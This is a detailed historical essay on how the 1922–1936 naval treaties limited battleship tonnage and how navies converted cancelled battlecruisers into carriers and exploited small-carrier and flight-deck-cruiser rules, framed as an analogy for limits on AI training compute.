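# How naval power moved from treaty-limited battleships to aircraft carriers and submarines, and whether AI capability could move the same way

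## What the naval treaties limited and how they measured it

The largest naval powers signed three treaties that limited their warships: the Washington Treaty of 6 February 1922, the London Treaty of 22 April 1930 and a second London treaty of 25 March 1936. The first dealt mainly with battleships, which it limited by weight. Between 1922 and 1936, navies also put money and thought into aircraft carriers, cruisers, submarines and aircraft. This history raises the question of whether limiting one measurable source of power shifts power to sources the rule does not count. The same question applies to proposals to limit the computing power used to train AI models.

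Under the 1922 treaty, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to arms control analyst Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). Krepon takes the usual view that the limits redirected naval competition, in this case into heavy cruisers and submarines, and concludes that the treaty's ten-year "holiday" from battleship building was a fiction. The tonnage given up shows that this is too strong as a description of battleships. We can't tell whether the effort saved on those ships went into other kinds of naval power without knowing exactly what each treaty counted.

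### The building race of 1919 to 1921

The First World War removed the German navy, whose crews scuttled most of their interned ships at Scapa Flow in June 1919, but the winners kept building. The American programme of 1916 comprised ten battleships and six battlecruisers (ships with a battleship's guns, more speed and thinner armour). Congress had required the navy to start every ship by July 1919, but emergency wartime construction delayed the work. A further act that month removed the deadline (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938), and the programme went ahead in peacetime. President Wilson wanted a larger one. His 1919 proposal would have added over fifty first-line vessels, and the American fleet would have surpassed the British one, according to the navy historians Somogyi and Blanton (2022) in *The Washington Naval Treaty*.

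Japan's parliament voted for a fleet of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. By late 1921, Japanese yards had launched one of these battleships, the *Mutsu*, and were building two more battleships and two battlecruisers. They had collected material for another pair, and eight further ships were planned. Britain had the most capital ships, but most were older designs, and in 1921 its government asked Parliament for four new ones. The Dominion's *The British Naval Programme* (1921) reported that some members thought battleships were obsolete. Amery, who spoke for the Admiralty, replied that neither aircraft nor submarines had yet replaced the capital ship, which remained the "kernel and pivot of naval warfare".

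The doubters already had grounds for their view. German submarines had done enormous damage to British merchant shipping, the battle fleets had fought at Jutland without a decisive result, and the American airman Billy Mitchell was publicly arguing that bombs could sink battleships. The U.S. Naval Institute's later history of the treaty system lists these doubts among the reasons statesmen were willing to discuss limits. The doubts also bear on what caused the move away from the battleship, since some of it might have happened without any treaty.

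Money was the more immediate reason. The United States had fallen into recession, and France and Italy had war damage to repair. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that moderates in Japan feared a naval race would hurt the economy, and that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that limits would also shrink the American fleet. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, argues that the treaty gave Japan much more tonnage than its economy could have won in an open race. That seems right given what American yards produced in the 1940s, though few Japanese admirals agreed at the time.

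### Why tonnage

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 with a list of ships to scrap. Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921) prints his speech and the American proposal. Hughes argued that each new ship gave a rival a reason to build another, so no agreement about how to compete could hold and the building had to stop. He offered to scrap all fifteen American capital ships then under construction, on which the country had already spent over $330 million, along with most of its older battleships. The plan would scrap 66 ships totaling 1,878,043 tons across the three navies, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

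Hughes needed a number to compare navies. His naval experts had advised him that capital-ship tonnage could fairly represent the strength of a whole navy, because every other type of ship should bear a reasonable relation to it. But capital-ship tonnage measures a fleet's strength only while navies keep the other types in proportion, and a limit on capital ships gives them a reason to stop doing so.

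Tonnage limits were practical for battleships because the ships were hard to hide. Each one spent years on a slipway, where rivals could see it, and cost too much to go unnoticed in a national budget. There were also few enough battleships for the treaty to list each one by name. Aircraft had none of these qualities. The lack of limits on them, the best-known gap in the treaties, was deliberate. On the first day of the conference, the drafters of the American proposal explained that they considered a limit impracticable because navies could readily adapt commercial aircraft.

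The same proposal would have allowed the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, 90,000 tons of submarines and 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers, with three-fifths of each figure for Japan. Papers Past's *Capital Ships* reported in December 1921 that France accepted its share of capital ships but refused the same ratio for cruisers, torpedo craft and submarines. The final treaty set no totals for those classes. It kept the carrier totals but raised them to 135,000 tons.

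The negotiators still had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage. When they discussed two new British battleships of 35,000 tons, they found that the American method gave 37,000, according to Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*. They settled on standard displacement, the weight in tons of 2,240 pounds of a ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. Because fuel did not count, a navy could load its ships for long ocean passages without using up its allowance. Ships already complete kept their old national ratings, so the official totals in the early years mixed several methods of measurement.

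Even among battleships, tonnage was a reasonable but rough proxy for strength. Press reports in December 1921 gave Britain 582,050 tons and America 525,850, but treated the two as equal because the British ships were older. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* compares guns instead. In the early 1930s the American navy had the same number of capital ships as the British and over 35 percent more heavy guns, but only about 10 percent more firepower by weight of metal. The American advantage over Japan in weight of metal was about 73 percent, close to the 67 percent that the tonnage ratio implied.

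The treaty provided for no inspectors and relied on governments to declare what they built. Each government had to tell the others which capital ships and carriers it was replacing and, for each new ship, when it laid the keel and finished the work, the standard displacement, and the length, beam and draught. Other navies could use the dimensions to check the declared displacement, but only roughly, and Naval Gazing reports extensive Japanese cheating.

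### The battleship limits of 1922

The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun above 8 inches in calibre. The definition therefore also set the upper limit for lesser warships. For a navy that wanted a strong ship outside its battleship total, the obvious design was a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns, which became known as the "treaty cruiser".

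The limit on total replacement tonnage for capital ships was 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Together, the tonnage limits in effect set the number of ships, since 525,000 tons is exactly fifteen battleships of the maximum size, 315,000 is nine and 175,000 is five. The replacement tables for the three largest navies end in 1942 with fifteen ships each for the United States and the British Empire and nine for Japan.

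Some modern accounts, including Somogyi and Blanton's, give the limits as 500,000 tons for the two largest navies and 300,000 for Japan. Those were the figures in Hughes's opening offer, which The Spectator (1921) reported a week after the speech. They rose during the bargaining because Japan wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, and in return the United States finished two more ships and Britain gained the right to build two new ones.

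The fleets were to reach these totals gradually, as new ships replaced old ones. At first the British kept 22 ships totalling 580,450 tons, the Americans 18 totalling 500,650 and the Japanese 10 totalling 301,320. A ship had to be twenty years old before a new one could replace it. No signatory could lay down a capital ship before 12 November 1931, apart from the two British ships and some tonnage that France and Italy could begin from 1927. The drafters evidently took air and submarine attack seriously in 1922, because they let navies modernise the ships they kept only to defend against those two threats, with at most 3,000 tons of added weight per ship.

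Within six months of the treaty taking effect, a navy had to strip each ship it had to scrap of its guns, ammunition, fire-control gear and either its armour or its engines. Within eighteen months of the same date, it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. Each power could instead rebuild two of these ships as aircraft carriers.

American code-breakers had read Japan's cables and confirmed that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent of the American total. Katō accepted that ratio in exchange for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong but not Hawaii or Singapore. The freeze meant that an American fleet crossing the ocean would arrive without a strong base to support it. This gave American planners a reason to want long-range submarines and carriers that was unrelated to the limit on battleship tonnage,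 which makes it harder to attribute those ships to that limit.

### What each treaty counted

A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the limits to smaller warships but failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The London conference of 1930 succeeded. Its *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on the naval reference site NavWeaps, limited the totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. The 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, also on NavWeaps, dropped the totals and regulated only the design of individual ships.

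The table shows the three treaties' limits by type of ship. Totals are in thousands of tons, in the order United States, British Empire, Japan, then France and Italy where the totals applied to them. "General limits" means the 1922 rule that warships other than capital ships and carriers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches.

| Type | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
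|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | Total: 525 / 525 / 315 / 175 / 175. Size: 35,000 tons. Gun: 16 in. | 1922 limits continue; no new keels 1931–36, with exceptions for France and Italy | No total. Size: 35,000 tons. Gun: 14 in., or 16 in. if any Washington signatory held out |
| Carriers above 10,000 tons | Total: 135 / 135 / 81 / 60 / 60. Size: 27,000 tons, with up to two of 33,000. Gun: 8 in. | 1922 limits continue | No total. Size: 23,000 tons. Gun: 6.1 in. |
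| Carriers of 10,000 tons or less | No total. Gun: 8 in. | Inside the 1922 carrier total. Gun: 6.1 in. | Same limits as larger carriers |
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 in.) | No total. General limits | Total: 180 / 146.8 / 108.4, and at most 18 / 15 / 12 ships. Size and gun as in 1922 | No new ships before 1943 |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 in. or less) | No total. General limits | Total: 143.5 / 192.2 / 100.45. Size: 10,000 tons. Gun: 6.1 in. | No total. Size: 8,000 tons until 1943. Gun: 6.1 in. |
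| Destroyers | No total. General limits | Total: 150 / 150 / 105.5. Size: 1,850 tons. Gun: 5.1 in. | No total, and no limits tighter than those on light cruisers |
| Submarines | No total. General limits | Total: 52.7 each. Size: 2,000 tons, with three of 2,800. Gun: 5.1 in., or 6.1 in. on those three | No total. Size: 2,000 tons. Gun: 5.1 in. |
| Small escorts and patrol craft | No total. General limits | No total up to 600 tons, or up to 2,000 tons if slow, lightly armed and without torpedoes | No total. Few restrictions up to 2,000 tons if slow and without torpedoes |
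| Tenders, transports and other auxiliaries | No total or size limit | No total or size limit if they lack listed fighting features | No total or size limit on a similar condition |
| Aircraft | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The 1922 treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines a navy could build. It capped total carrier tonnage, but the cap was generous, the navies had barely begun to fill it, and carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count toward it. The London Treaty of 1930 closed most of these gaps, including the exemption for small carriers. Its size and gun limits for submarines applied to all five signatories, but its limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. France and Italy could still build as many of these ships as they could afford. Any effort that the treaties displaced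 into other ships should therefore look different before and after 1930, and different in France than in Japan.

A limit on total tonnage makes a navy choose between ships, because each ship it builds leaves less tonnage for others. A limit on the size or guns of each ship leaves the number open and favours navies that can fit the most into the permitted hull. The 1936 treaty used only this second kind of limit. To close a gap between classes, it barred new capital ships below 17,500 tons until 1943, since they would have outgunned any cruiser at a fraction of a battleship's price. It also required each government to announce its building programme every year and to give the details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel.

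### How the system lapsed

The Washington Treaty ran to 31 December 1936 and would have continued after that date unless a signatory gave two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, and the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (1934), confirmed receipt in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as tightly as possible.

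At the London conference that opened in December 1935, the Japanese delegates asked for a common upper limit, meaning parity with the United States and Britain. They walked out on 15 January 1936 after failing to get it. The U.S. Naval Institute's history puts much of the blame on a faction of Japanese admirals, but also describes a change in economic thinking. In the 1920s governments had cut warships to restore prosperity. By the mid-1930s they had found that spending on warships revived growth, so saving money was no longer a strong reason to limit them. The London Treaty of 1930 expired on the same day as the Washington Treaty, except for its rules on how submarines must treat merchant ships, which had no end date.

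The United States, France, Britain and most of the Dominions signed the 1936 treaty, which was to last until the end of 1942. Japan and Italy did not sign, so the treaty included several escape clauses. The 14-inch gun limit would revert to 16 inches if any Washington signatory had not accepted it by 1 April 1937, and the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941* documents Japan's refusal. If an outside power authorised, built or bought a capital ship, carrier or submarine beyond the limits, any party could notify the others, consult them and, after three months, exceed the limits as far as it judged necessary for its security. A similar clause allowed parties to resume building larger cruisers, and a party at war could suspend any of its obligations.

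The 1930 treaty had such a clause for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, under which one party's increase entitled the other two to increase in proportion. Under the 1936 version, one oversized ship built by a country outside the treaty was enough to free every party from the size and gun limits. Japan laid down two 25,000-ton carriers in 1937 and 1938, each 2,000 tons above the 1936 maximum. The American navy sped up work on a new carrier design, which Somogyi and Blanton put at 30,000 tons.

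## Turning cancelled battlecruisers into aircraft carriers

The Washington Treaty limited large aircraft carriers as well as battleships, contrary to the common account that navies built carriers because the treaty did not limit them. Every carrier above 10,000 tons counted toward a national total, which was 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain. New Zealand's delegate noted in his 1922 report, now in the National Library of New Zealand, that carriers were the only auxiliary warships for which the conference had agreed a fixed ratio.

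Carriers had their own category, though, and in 1922 it was mostly empty, while the battleship category was full. Somogyi and Blanton think this difference did a lot to encourage carrier construction. If they are right, the early growth of carriers came from navies using an allowance the negotiators had deliberately given them, rather than from getting around the treaty. How much a navy could add in a category depended on its unused allowance, meaning what the treaty let it own minus what it already owned. The United States had a much larger unused carrier allowance than Britain, although both had the same total allowance.

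### How the negotiators reached 135,000 tons

When the naval committee discussed aircraft carriers on 30 December 1921, other delegations asked for more than Hughes had first proposed. According to Papers Past's *Cruiser Maximum*, the Italian delegate complained that Italy's share would allow only one ship, when it needed two to keep one always in service. Admiral de Bon wanted three ships of 20,000 tons for France, two for home waters and one for the colonies, where he thought aircraft would be useful for police work. Katō asked for three ships totalling 81,000 tons for Japan.

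The tonnage totals came from multiplying a number of ships by a maximum size. Papers Past's *Washington Conference* reports that the agreement allowed five carriers each for the United States and Britain and three for Japan. At 27,000 tons per ship, the totals are exactly 135,000 tons and 81,000 tons. France and Italy got three smaller ships each. The final treaty kept the tonnage totals but dropped the limit on the number of ships, so a navy could divide its total among as many carriers as it liked.

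The negotiators had little experience of aircraft carriers to draw on. Only Britain had a carrier in service, and Lord Lee, who headed the British Admiralty, reminded the committee that the type was still experimental.

### Article IX and the 33,000-ton exception

Article IX of the treaty limits carriers to 27,000 tons each, but lets each navy build up to two of as much as 33,000 tons if its total carrier tonnage stays within the treaty limit. "In order to effect economy", the navy may use for these larger carriers any two ships, finished or unfinished, that it would otherwise have to scrap. Article XIII prohibits turning any other ship on the scrapping lists back into a warship. The text in the UK Foreign Office's edition also limits the larger carriers to eight heavy guns each instead of the usual ten.

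The American delegation proposed the exception with particular ships in mind. *Sizing the Carriers* (Tangredi, 2021) explains that the US Navy had already picked two unfinished battlecruisers to convert and thought each would probably displace 33,000 tons as a carrier, so the conference adopted that figure. Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, advised the delegation and, in Tangredi's account, more or less arranged the allowance himself.

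The estimate was too low. The two ships, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, came out at about 36,000 tons each. Engines with half the power would have saved the weight, but they would have made the ships about seven knots slower, which the navy refused to accept. It used the clause that let navies add up to 3,000 tons to a ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. Adding this to the 33,000 tons in Article IX gave the 36,000 that the designers needed.

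This is hard to reconcile with the treaty. The clause does name carriers, although Tangredi describes it as one about battleships that the Americans extended to carriers. But it covers only "retained" ships and allows the extra protection only on "existing tonnage". *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were unfinished hulls, and the treaty lists both among the American ships to scrap. The drafters evidently had in mind older ships that a navy would modernise later. Tangredi leaves open whether the United States convinced the other powers or only itself, and he cites Emily Goldman, who wrote a history of the naval treaties, as calling the American use of the clause a violation. No other signatory challenged it. The navy counted each ship as 33,000 tons towards its carrier total, which left a combined 6,000 tons uncounted.

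### The conversions in four navies

*Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service in 1927, could exceed 31 knots, and remained the largest American carriers until 1945. The navy rated *Saratoga* for 74 aircraft, and Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, who commanded the battle fleet's aircraft, later raised this to 90. A plan of *Lexington* in the Chicago Tribune's *The U. S. Navy Outstripped* shows eight 8-inch guns, the most that Article IX allowed. Evidently the designers did not yet trust aircraft to defend the ship.

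The expected saving from conversion under Article IX was small. Early estimates put a new carrier at $27.1 million and a conversion at $22.4 million, excluding the $6.7 million already spent on each hull. Tangredi gives the original estimate as $21 million per ship and the final cost as $40 million, an overrun of about 90 percent. A new design might also have gone over budget, so the overrun doesn't prove that conversion cost more.

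Japan chose two battlecruisers, *Amagi* and *Akagi*, for conversion. On 1 September 1923, two weeks after the treaty took effect, the Great Kantō earthquake wrecked *Amagi*'s hull at the Yokosuka yard. The navy replaced it with *Kaga*, a battleship that was also due for scrapping. The substitution was legal because Article IX allowed the conversion of "any two" ships due for scrapping. *Kaga* was still available because navies had eighteen months from August 1923 to finish their scrapping.

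Japan declared both carriers at 26,900 tons, just under the ordinary limit. It needed permission to reuse the hulls but, on paper, not to exceed that limit. The declared figures left 27,200 tons of Japan's total, enough for one more carrier of the normal maximum size. Each ship carried about sixty aircraft at first. *Akagi* could make about 32 knots and *Kaga*, with its battleship hull, about 27. According to Somogyi and Blanton, the navy rebuilt both between 1934 and 1938 to carry more aircraft.

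Britain converted *Courageous* and *Glorious*, two fast, lightly armoured wartime ships with 15-inch guns. The treaty lists neither among the capital ships that Britain could keep or had to scrap, so the Royal Navy did not need Article IX to reuse them. It did not need the larger size either, since *Carrier Evolution IV* (MacDonald, 1962) puts the converted *Glorious* at 26,500 tons. The conversion of *Glorious* lasted from 1924 to 1930. Each ship carried up to 48 aircraft and could make about 30 knots.

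France completed *Béarn* in 1927 on the hull of an unfinished battleship. Article II required only the United States, Britain and Japan to dispose of their unfinished capital ships, so France was also free to convert one without special permission. MacDonald lists *Béarn*'s displacement as 28,400 tons, which probably includes fuel, and its speed as 21.5 knots, which he says severely limited its usefulness. It carried up to forty aircraft. By the declared figures, only the United States used the 33,000-ton exception.

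### How the United States used the other 69,000 tons

*Lexington* and *Saratoga* counted as 66,000 tons of the American navy's 135,000-ton allowance, leaving 69,000 tons. In 1927 the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy, recommended building one 13,800-ton carrier a year for five years, which would use exactly the remaining tonnage. Tangredi adds that 13,800 tons was the smallest size that allowed a flight deck of acceptable length.

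Moffett supported the plan because he believed many small carriers would provide more flight deck than a few large ones. He also argued that British and Japanese experience showed small carriers keeping more aircraft in operation than the same tonnage of large ships. Admiral Hughes, the chief of naval operations, said each new ship would carry 76 aircraft, according to Papers Past's *'Planes for American Navy* (1928). That is about 5.5 aircraft per thousand tons. *Saratoga* originally carried 74 aircraft on 36,000 tons, or about two per thousand. Because its total tonnage was limited, the navy had good reason to consider this ratio, although it leaves out speed and protection.

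The planners also had no large carriers of their own to learn from, because the General Board settled on the small design before *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service. Opinion stayed divided long afterwards. As late as January 1937, the Chicago Tribune reported that naval experts considered *Lexington* too large and thought smaller ships would do the work equally well.

Congress authorised only one of the five ships, in February 1929. This was *Ranger*, and money shaped it as much as tonnage did. Design work stopped in early 1930 while the government waited for the London conference. When the shipyards submitted their bids that September, the lowest was about $2.16 million above what Congress had provided. MacDonald describes what the navy's bureaus then removed:

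- They gave up the catapults and a proposed extra lift for moving aircraft between decks.
- They reduced the ammunition storage and the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft.
- They substituted bombers for torpedo planes, which saved the cost of buying torpedoes.
- They left the workshops near the stern, although officers on the two large carriers had found that vibration there made precise work impossible at about 22 knots.

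*Ranger* entered service in June 1934 at 14,500 tons, 700 more than planned, and could operate 75 aircraft. Tangredi lists its weaknesses as low speed, a lack of underwater protection and, at first, an inability to carry torpedo bombers. It was also too small to handle aircraft as they grew larger and needed more maintenance. The ship's limited tonnage explains its low speed and lack of protection fairly well, but its initial inability to carry torpedo bombers was due to a budget cut.

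Tangredi also writes that the navy built *Ranger* at 18,000 tons instead of 13,800 because studies had shown that 4,000 more tons would add fifteen aircraft. But 18,000 tons is the ship's full displacement, including fuel, while 13,800 was its planned standard displacement. The standard displacement grew by 700 tons.

The studies don't show that a larger ship carried more aircraft per ton, either. Fifteen aircraft for 4,000 tons is fewer than four per thousand tons, a lower rate than *Ranger*'s. Moffett changed his mind for other reasons. In a 1931 letter to the Secretary of the Navy, he argued that a larger ship could have more speed, more watertight compartments, armour over its machinery and magazines, and more room for aircraft.

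In a memorandum of May 1931, the Bureau of Aeronautics made similar points before the shipyard had laid *Ranger*'s keel. The navy had approved two more carriers like *Ranger*, and the bureau proposed a speed of 32.5 knots, four fast lifts, a protective deck and better defence against torpedoes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Pictorial Essex More Ship More Class* (1975) dates the resulting 20,000-ton design to 1931. By September 1932 the General Board had come to regard 20,000 tons as the minimum for an effective carrier and was asking for two ships of that size, which became *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*.

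The table shows how the navy used up the American total, with tonnages from MacDonald. He calls *Enterprise* similar to *Yorktown*, so the table lists both at the same displacement.

| Ship | Entered service | Tons charged | Tons left of 135,000 | Speed in knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 1927 | 66,000 | 69,000 | Over 31 |
| *Ranger* | 1934 | 14,500 | 54,500 | 29.4 (planned) |
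| *Yorktown* | 1937 | 19,800 | 34,700 | 33.6 (on trials) |
| *Enterprise* | 1938 | 19,800 | 14,900 | Similar to *Yorktown* |
| *Wasp* | 1940 | 14,700 | 200 | 29.5 |

*Wasp* is the clearest case of the treaty deciding a carrier's size. When the navy got approval for the ship in 1934, the General Board already wanted 20,000-ton carriers, but too little treaty tonnage remained to build one. Tangredi instead explains the return to a small ship by noting that the approval came before *Ranger* had shown its faults. The designers gave *Wasp* only limited underwater protection to save size, weight and cost.

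Even the small *Wasp* depended on the generous reading of the 3,000-ton clause. If the navy had counted *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at their real 36,000 tons each, it would have had 8,900 tons left after *Enterprise*, and *Wasp* as built would have put it 5,800 tons over the limit.

### Whether the "experimental" carriers counted

Tangredi writes that the conference declared the first American and Japanese carriers, *Langley* and *Hōshō*, experimental, so they did not count against the tonnage limits. Somogyi and Blanton write that the exemption also covered the British carriers of the time. Article VIII of the treaty does treat all carrier tonnage built or building on 12 November 1921 as experimental, but it exempts that tonnage only from the twenty-year rule for replacements. Navies could replace this tonnage "within the total tonnage limit prescribed in Article VII, without regard to its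 age", but the ships still counted against that limit for as long as a navy kept them as carriers.

American practice is less clear. MacDonald also leaves *Langley*, a converted coal ship, out of the American total, as does the calculation that produces 69,000 tons. He adds that replacing *Langley* would have violated the treaty, though Article VIII expressly allowed it. After the government had approved *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, the General Board asked for a 15,200-ton ship to replace *Langley*. That was exactly what remained of the treaty's 135,000-ton limit after subtracting 66,000 tons for the two conversions, 13,800 for *Ranger* as planned and 40,000 for *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*.

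The Board's request therefore makes sense as a plan to retire *Langley* and build up to the total tonnage allowed. This explanation fits Tangredi's own notes, which record that the United States counted *Langley* toward its total after a shipbuilding act of 1934 and that the navy turned it into a seaplane tender in 1936. *Hōshō* was slightly under 10,000 tons, so the 1922 limits did not apply to it, whether or not it was experimental.

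The rule mattered more for Britain, which had the most old carriers. Tangredi counts five British carriers in commission by the time of the treaty and two under construction, and says all but the first displaced 26,000 to 29,000 tons. He concludes that the Royal Navy was almost at its limit. If his range includes the two ships under construction, these figures can't be right, because six ships of at least 26,000 tons would total at least 156,000 tons, which is over the limit.

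Somogyi and Blanton name only four British carriers: *Argus*, *Furious*, and *Eagle* and *Hermes*, which they describe as still under construction. This lower count fits later events better, since Britain went on to add *Courageous* and *Glorious* under the same total. It also weakens Tangredi's suggestion that the 27,000-ton limit came from the size of existing British ships.

The old ships later held Britain back. According to Defense Media Network, the Royal Navy knew its wartime carriers were obsolete but doubted that a government short of money would replace them. The treaty allowed Britain to scrap and replace these ships at any time, so the obstacle was the budget. But the old carriers counted toward Britain's tonnage limit while they stayed in service, and a large British carrier programme had to wait until the limit on total tonnage lapsed. The United States had almost no old carrier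 tonnage, so it could use nearly all of its allowance on new ships.

### The allowance as a target for Congress

A limit well above what a navy owns can also help it ask for money. Tangredi calls the 135,000-ton figure "a godsend" for American naval aviation. The navy's leaders had expected far less. He quotes Goldman's finding that every building programme the General Board had sent to Congress since 1918 included at least one carrier, and that Congress had authorised none of them. After the treaty, the navy's leaders could argue that the country needed to build up to its limit to stay level with the other signatories. Admiral Hughes used the figure in January 1928, when he told a House committee that the five proposed carriers would bring the United States to 135,000 tons, as Papers Past records.

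Tangredi says that Congress "eventually accepted" this argument. In 1929 it authorised only one of the five carriers. The navy got the money for *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* from the Public Works Administration, an agency that funded construction to create jobs during the Depression. Congress did not authorise a fleet of the full treaty size until the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934, which included the carrier that became *Wasp*.

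When the treaty expired at the end of 1936, American carriers in service totaled 80,500 tons by the navy's own count, about 60 percent of the limit. They reached the old limit in April 1940, more than three years after it had ended. The allowance gave the navy a good argument for building carriers, but the government did not fund enough ships to fill it until it had other reasons to spend. France and Italy also had allowances, but together they completed only one carrier, *Béarn*, before the war.

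American carrier building continued without slowing after the treaty limit on total carrier tonnage ended. In May 1938, with Japan building two large carriers outside the treaties, Congress authorised another 40,000 tons, which the navy used for *Hornet* and *Essex*. *Hornet* repeated the *Yorktown* design. *Essex* no longer had to fit within what remained of a national total, and its design grew from 25,000 to 26,500 tons, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

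## Small carriers, flight-deck cruisers and ships built for conversion

The national carrier totals applied only to ships that met the Washington Treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier. A warship had to be "in excess of 10,000 tons", "designed for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft", and built so that aircraft could take off from it and land on it. The totals therefore excluded carriers of 10,000 tons or less. They also excluded cruisers with flight decks, because these carried a cruiser's guns as well as aircraft, and ships without a flight deck, even if their designers had left room to add one.

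Japan used the exemption for small carriers once, and it laid down seven ships that it later converted into carriers. The American navy planned cruisers with flight decks but never built one.

### Why the line stood at 10,000 tons

The 1922 treaty gives no reason for the figure, but it matches the size limit that Article XI set for lesser warships. Papers Past records that the naval committee discussed this limit on 30 December 1921, the day it settled the carrier totals. Without a separate category for carriers, Article XI would have banned any carrier above that limit. The drafters needed the category only for those larger ships, so they apparently used the limit as its minimum size.

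The drafters may also have thought the exemption harmless. Tangredi cites Goldman's view that a carrier of 10,000 tons or less did not seem feasible at the time. Goldman points out that the American navy could have used the exemption to add flight decks, but Tangredi finds no sign that its leaders thought of this. The navy's planners later put the smallest useful carrier at 13,800 tons. Japan had better reason to think a smaller carrier would work, because it was already building *Hōshō* at just under 10,000 tons.

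### *Ryūjō*

Japan had 27,200 tons of its carrier allowance left after *Akagi* and *Kaga*. A ship that did not count against the allowance would add aircraft to the fleet without using any of that tonnage, so the navy planned *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons, with a single hangar for 24 aircraft. To save weight, the designers gave it a light hull and no armour except some plating beside the engines and magazines. Mitsubishi laid the keel at Yokohama on 26 November 1929.

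The navy then decided that 24 aircraft were too few to be effective and doubled the number to 48. According to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*, the designers added a second hangar on top of the first without enlarging the ship. This raised the hull's sides from 4.6 to 14.9 metres above the water. The hull was only about 20 metres wide.

While *Ryūjō was* on the slipway, the London conference removed the exemption for small carriers. The British government had proposed counting them toward the national totals and cutting the American and British totals to 100,000 tons. The conference agreed to count small carriers but rejected the cut. British Official Wireless' *Aircraft Carriers* reported that a sub-committee under the head of the British Admiralty agreed on 9 April 1930 to include them in the carrier category. The treaty signed on 22 April defined a carrier by its purpose, "whatever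 its displacement".

*Ryūjō* had been laid down less than five months earlier. The treaty made no exception for small carriers already built or begun, so *Ryūjō* would use up about 7,900 tons of Japan's remaining allowance, and *Hōshō* now counted too. The navy ordered the second hangar sometime between laying the keel and launching the ship in April 1931. If it did so after the London Treaty, the new rule may have encouraged the change, since a ship that used up allowance had to carry enough aircraft to justify it. Either way, the hull was small because of the old rule.

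*Ryūjō* entered service in May 1933 and was top-heavy. In March 1934 the torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in heavy weather. Its designers, like *Ryūjō*'s, had kept it small enough to escape treaty limits, since the London Treaty did not count warships under 600 tons. After the capsizing, the navy began checking the stability of all its ships. Between May and August 1934, a naval dockyard strengthened *Ryūjō*'s keel and added ballast and bulges along the hull. The navy also removed four of its twelve 5-inch guns to reduce weight high in the ship.

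These changes were not enough, and in September 1935 a typhoon damaged the bridge and flight deck and flooded the hangar. The yard then raised the bow by one deck, and the ship was out of service until the end of May 1936. *Ryūjō* had spent more than ten of its first 37 months under repair or reconstruction. Its standard displacement had grown to about 10,400 tons, so it would have counted as a carrier even under the 1922 definition.

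The navy wanted such a small hull because of the 10,000-ton line, but the line did not force it to put 48 aircraft on board. Combining the two made the ship unstable. The small hull also limited how the ship could use its aircraft. It could store 48 but operate only 37. By 1941 its rear lift was too small for every front-line type except one torpedo bomber, which fitted only at an angle with its wings folded.

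Even so, *Ryūjō* could make 29 knots and was useful against weak opposition. In April 1942 it was the only carrier in a force that sank 23 ships in the Bay of Bengal in three days. American carrier aircraft sank it that August. Japan completed no other carrier of this type.

### The American flight-deck cruiser

Moffett wanted more flight decks than the American carrier allowance permitted, so he drafted a plan for eight "flying deck cruisers" of 10,000 tons each. They would have guns forward and a flight deck over most of the ship behind the bridge. According to Tangredi, Moffett argued that these ships would be cruisers and would not count against the carrier total. The treaty's wording supports his argument, since a ship with a cruiser's armament was not designed exclusively to carry aircraft.

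The General Board rejected the idea of a flight-deck cruiser in 1925. Admiral William Pratt, who became chief of naval operations in 1930, supported it, though he saw the ship more as a cruiser than as a small carrier.

American delegates took the idea to the London conference and got it into the treaty. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1941) attributes their interest to a shortage of carrier tonnage. That explanation is doubtful for 1930, when the navy had the tonnage for new carriers but not the money to build them.

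Under the London Treaty, the text of which is on NavWeaps, a cruiser fitted with a landing deck did not count as a carrier, but a navy could fit such decks to at most 25 percent of its total cruiser tonnage. The treaty also banned landing decks on existing battleships, so navies could not partly convert those ships into carriers.

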